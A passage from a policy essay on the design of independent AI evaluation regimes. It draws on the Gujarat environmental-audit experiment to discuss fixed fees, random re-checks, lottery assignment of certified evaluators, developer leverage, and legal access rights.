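The safest arrangement is probably a levy whose rate the law fixes for several years. An outside auditor could check the fund's spending every year, which would address much of the concern that the fund is unaccountable without giving an official control of its budget. A legislature could still repeal the levy, but it would have to do so openly.

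### Cheap work for a fixed fee

An evaluator paid a fixed fee can save money by running fewer tests. In Gujarat, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings. Duflo and colleagues think higher pay would have changed little without the repeat checks.

However, when plants chose their auditors under the old system, competition also pushed the price below the cost of an honest audit. A fixed fee made it possible to audit properly, and the checks gave auditors a reason to do so.

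AI evaluations need more checking than Gujarat's audits did. If engineers repeat 20% of readings at random, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one of them repeated. If a fund checked one AI assessment in five, an evaluator that assessed only two models a year would have a 36% chance of having any of that year's work checked. Checking part of every assessment would be better.

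Accuracy bonuses would suit tests with clear scores, but they could do harm when a second team checks a judgement of overall risk. Evaluators might try to guess the second team's conclusion, and if each team expected the other to choose a cautious "moderate", they would agree even if that rating were wrong.

### Unqualified evaluators

Developers might fairly complain that a lottery could assign them an evaluator who doesn't understand their systems. In Gujarat, the lottery included only certified auditors. Each team needed members with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, at least two of whom had a year's experience. More auditors volunteered than the experiment could use, and the researchers assigned each firm plants in proportion to its number of certified teams.

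All of those auditors measured the same few pollutants with standard methods. AI evaluators' skills vary much more, so a fund would need a separate lottery for each speciality, and some lotteries would have very few names.

Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in fields such as finance, where learning a client's affairs takes a long time. This supports assigning AI evaluators for two years at a time.

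### Few payers, who also control access

A common fund for AI would have far fewer payers than most of these arrangements. Losing any one company's fee would have little effect on the PCAOB's budget, whereas an AI fund might get most of its money from three or four developers. Even if the levy is compulsory, a legislature may worry that raising it will lead a developer to move abroad or slow its investment. A single large developer can threaten this more credibly than one of several hundred plants in Gujarat can.

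Control of access is a more serious difference. The engineers in Gujarat could turn up at a plant unannounced and sample its wastewater. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change has now given government-assigned auditors a legal right to enter premises, take samples and see relevant documents. AI evaluators depend on the developer's cooperation for access, so they would need a similar legal right, with a deadline for the developer to comply.

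Each year, about 30% of the plants in Gujarat's new system submitted no audit, much the same as in the old one. Some disputed that the rules applied to them, some had closed and others risked a penalty. AI developers could similarly argue that a model used only inside the company doesn't need an assessment.

The plants that cleaned up did so because they faced penalties that most AI developers don't yet face. Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to close or have its electricity cut off, and when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened or took such action over 70% of the time. Plants slightly over the limit usually got a letter, and they hardly changed. If regulators can't act on a harsh evaluation, a developer has much less reason to fix the problems it identifies, even if the evaluator is fully independent.
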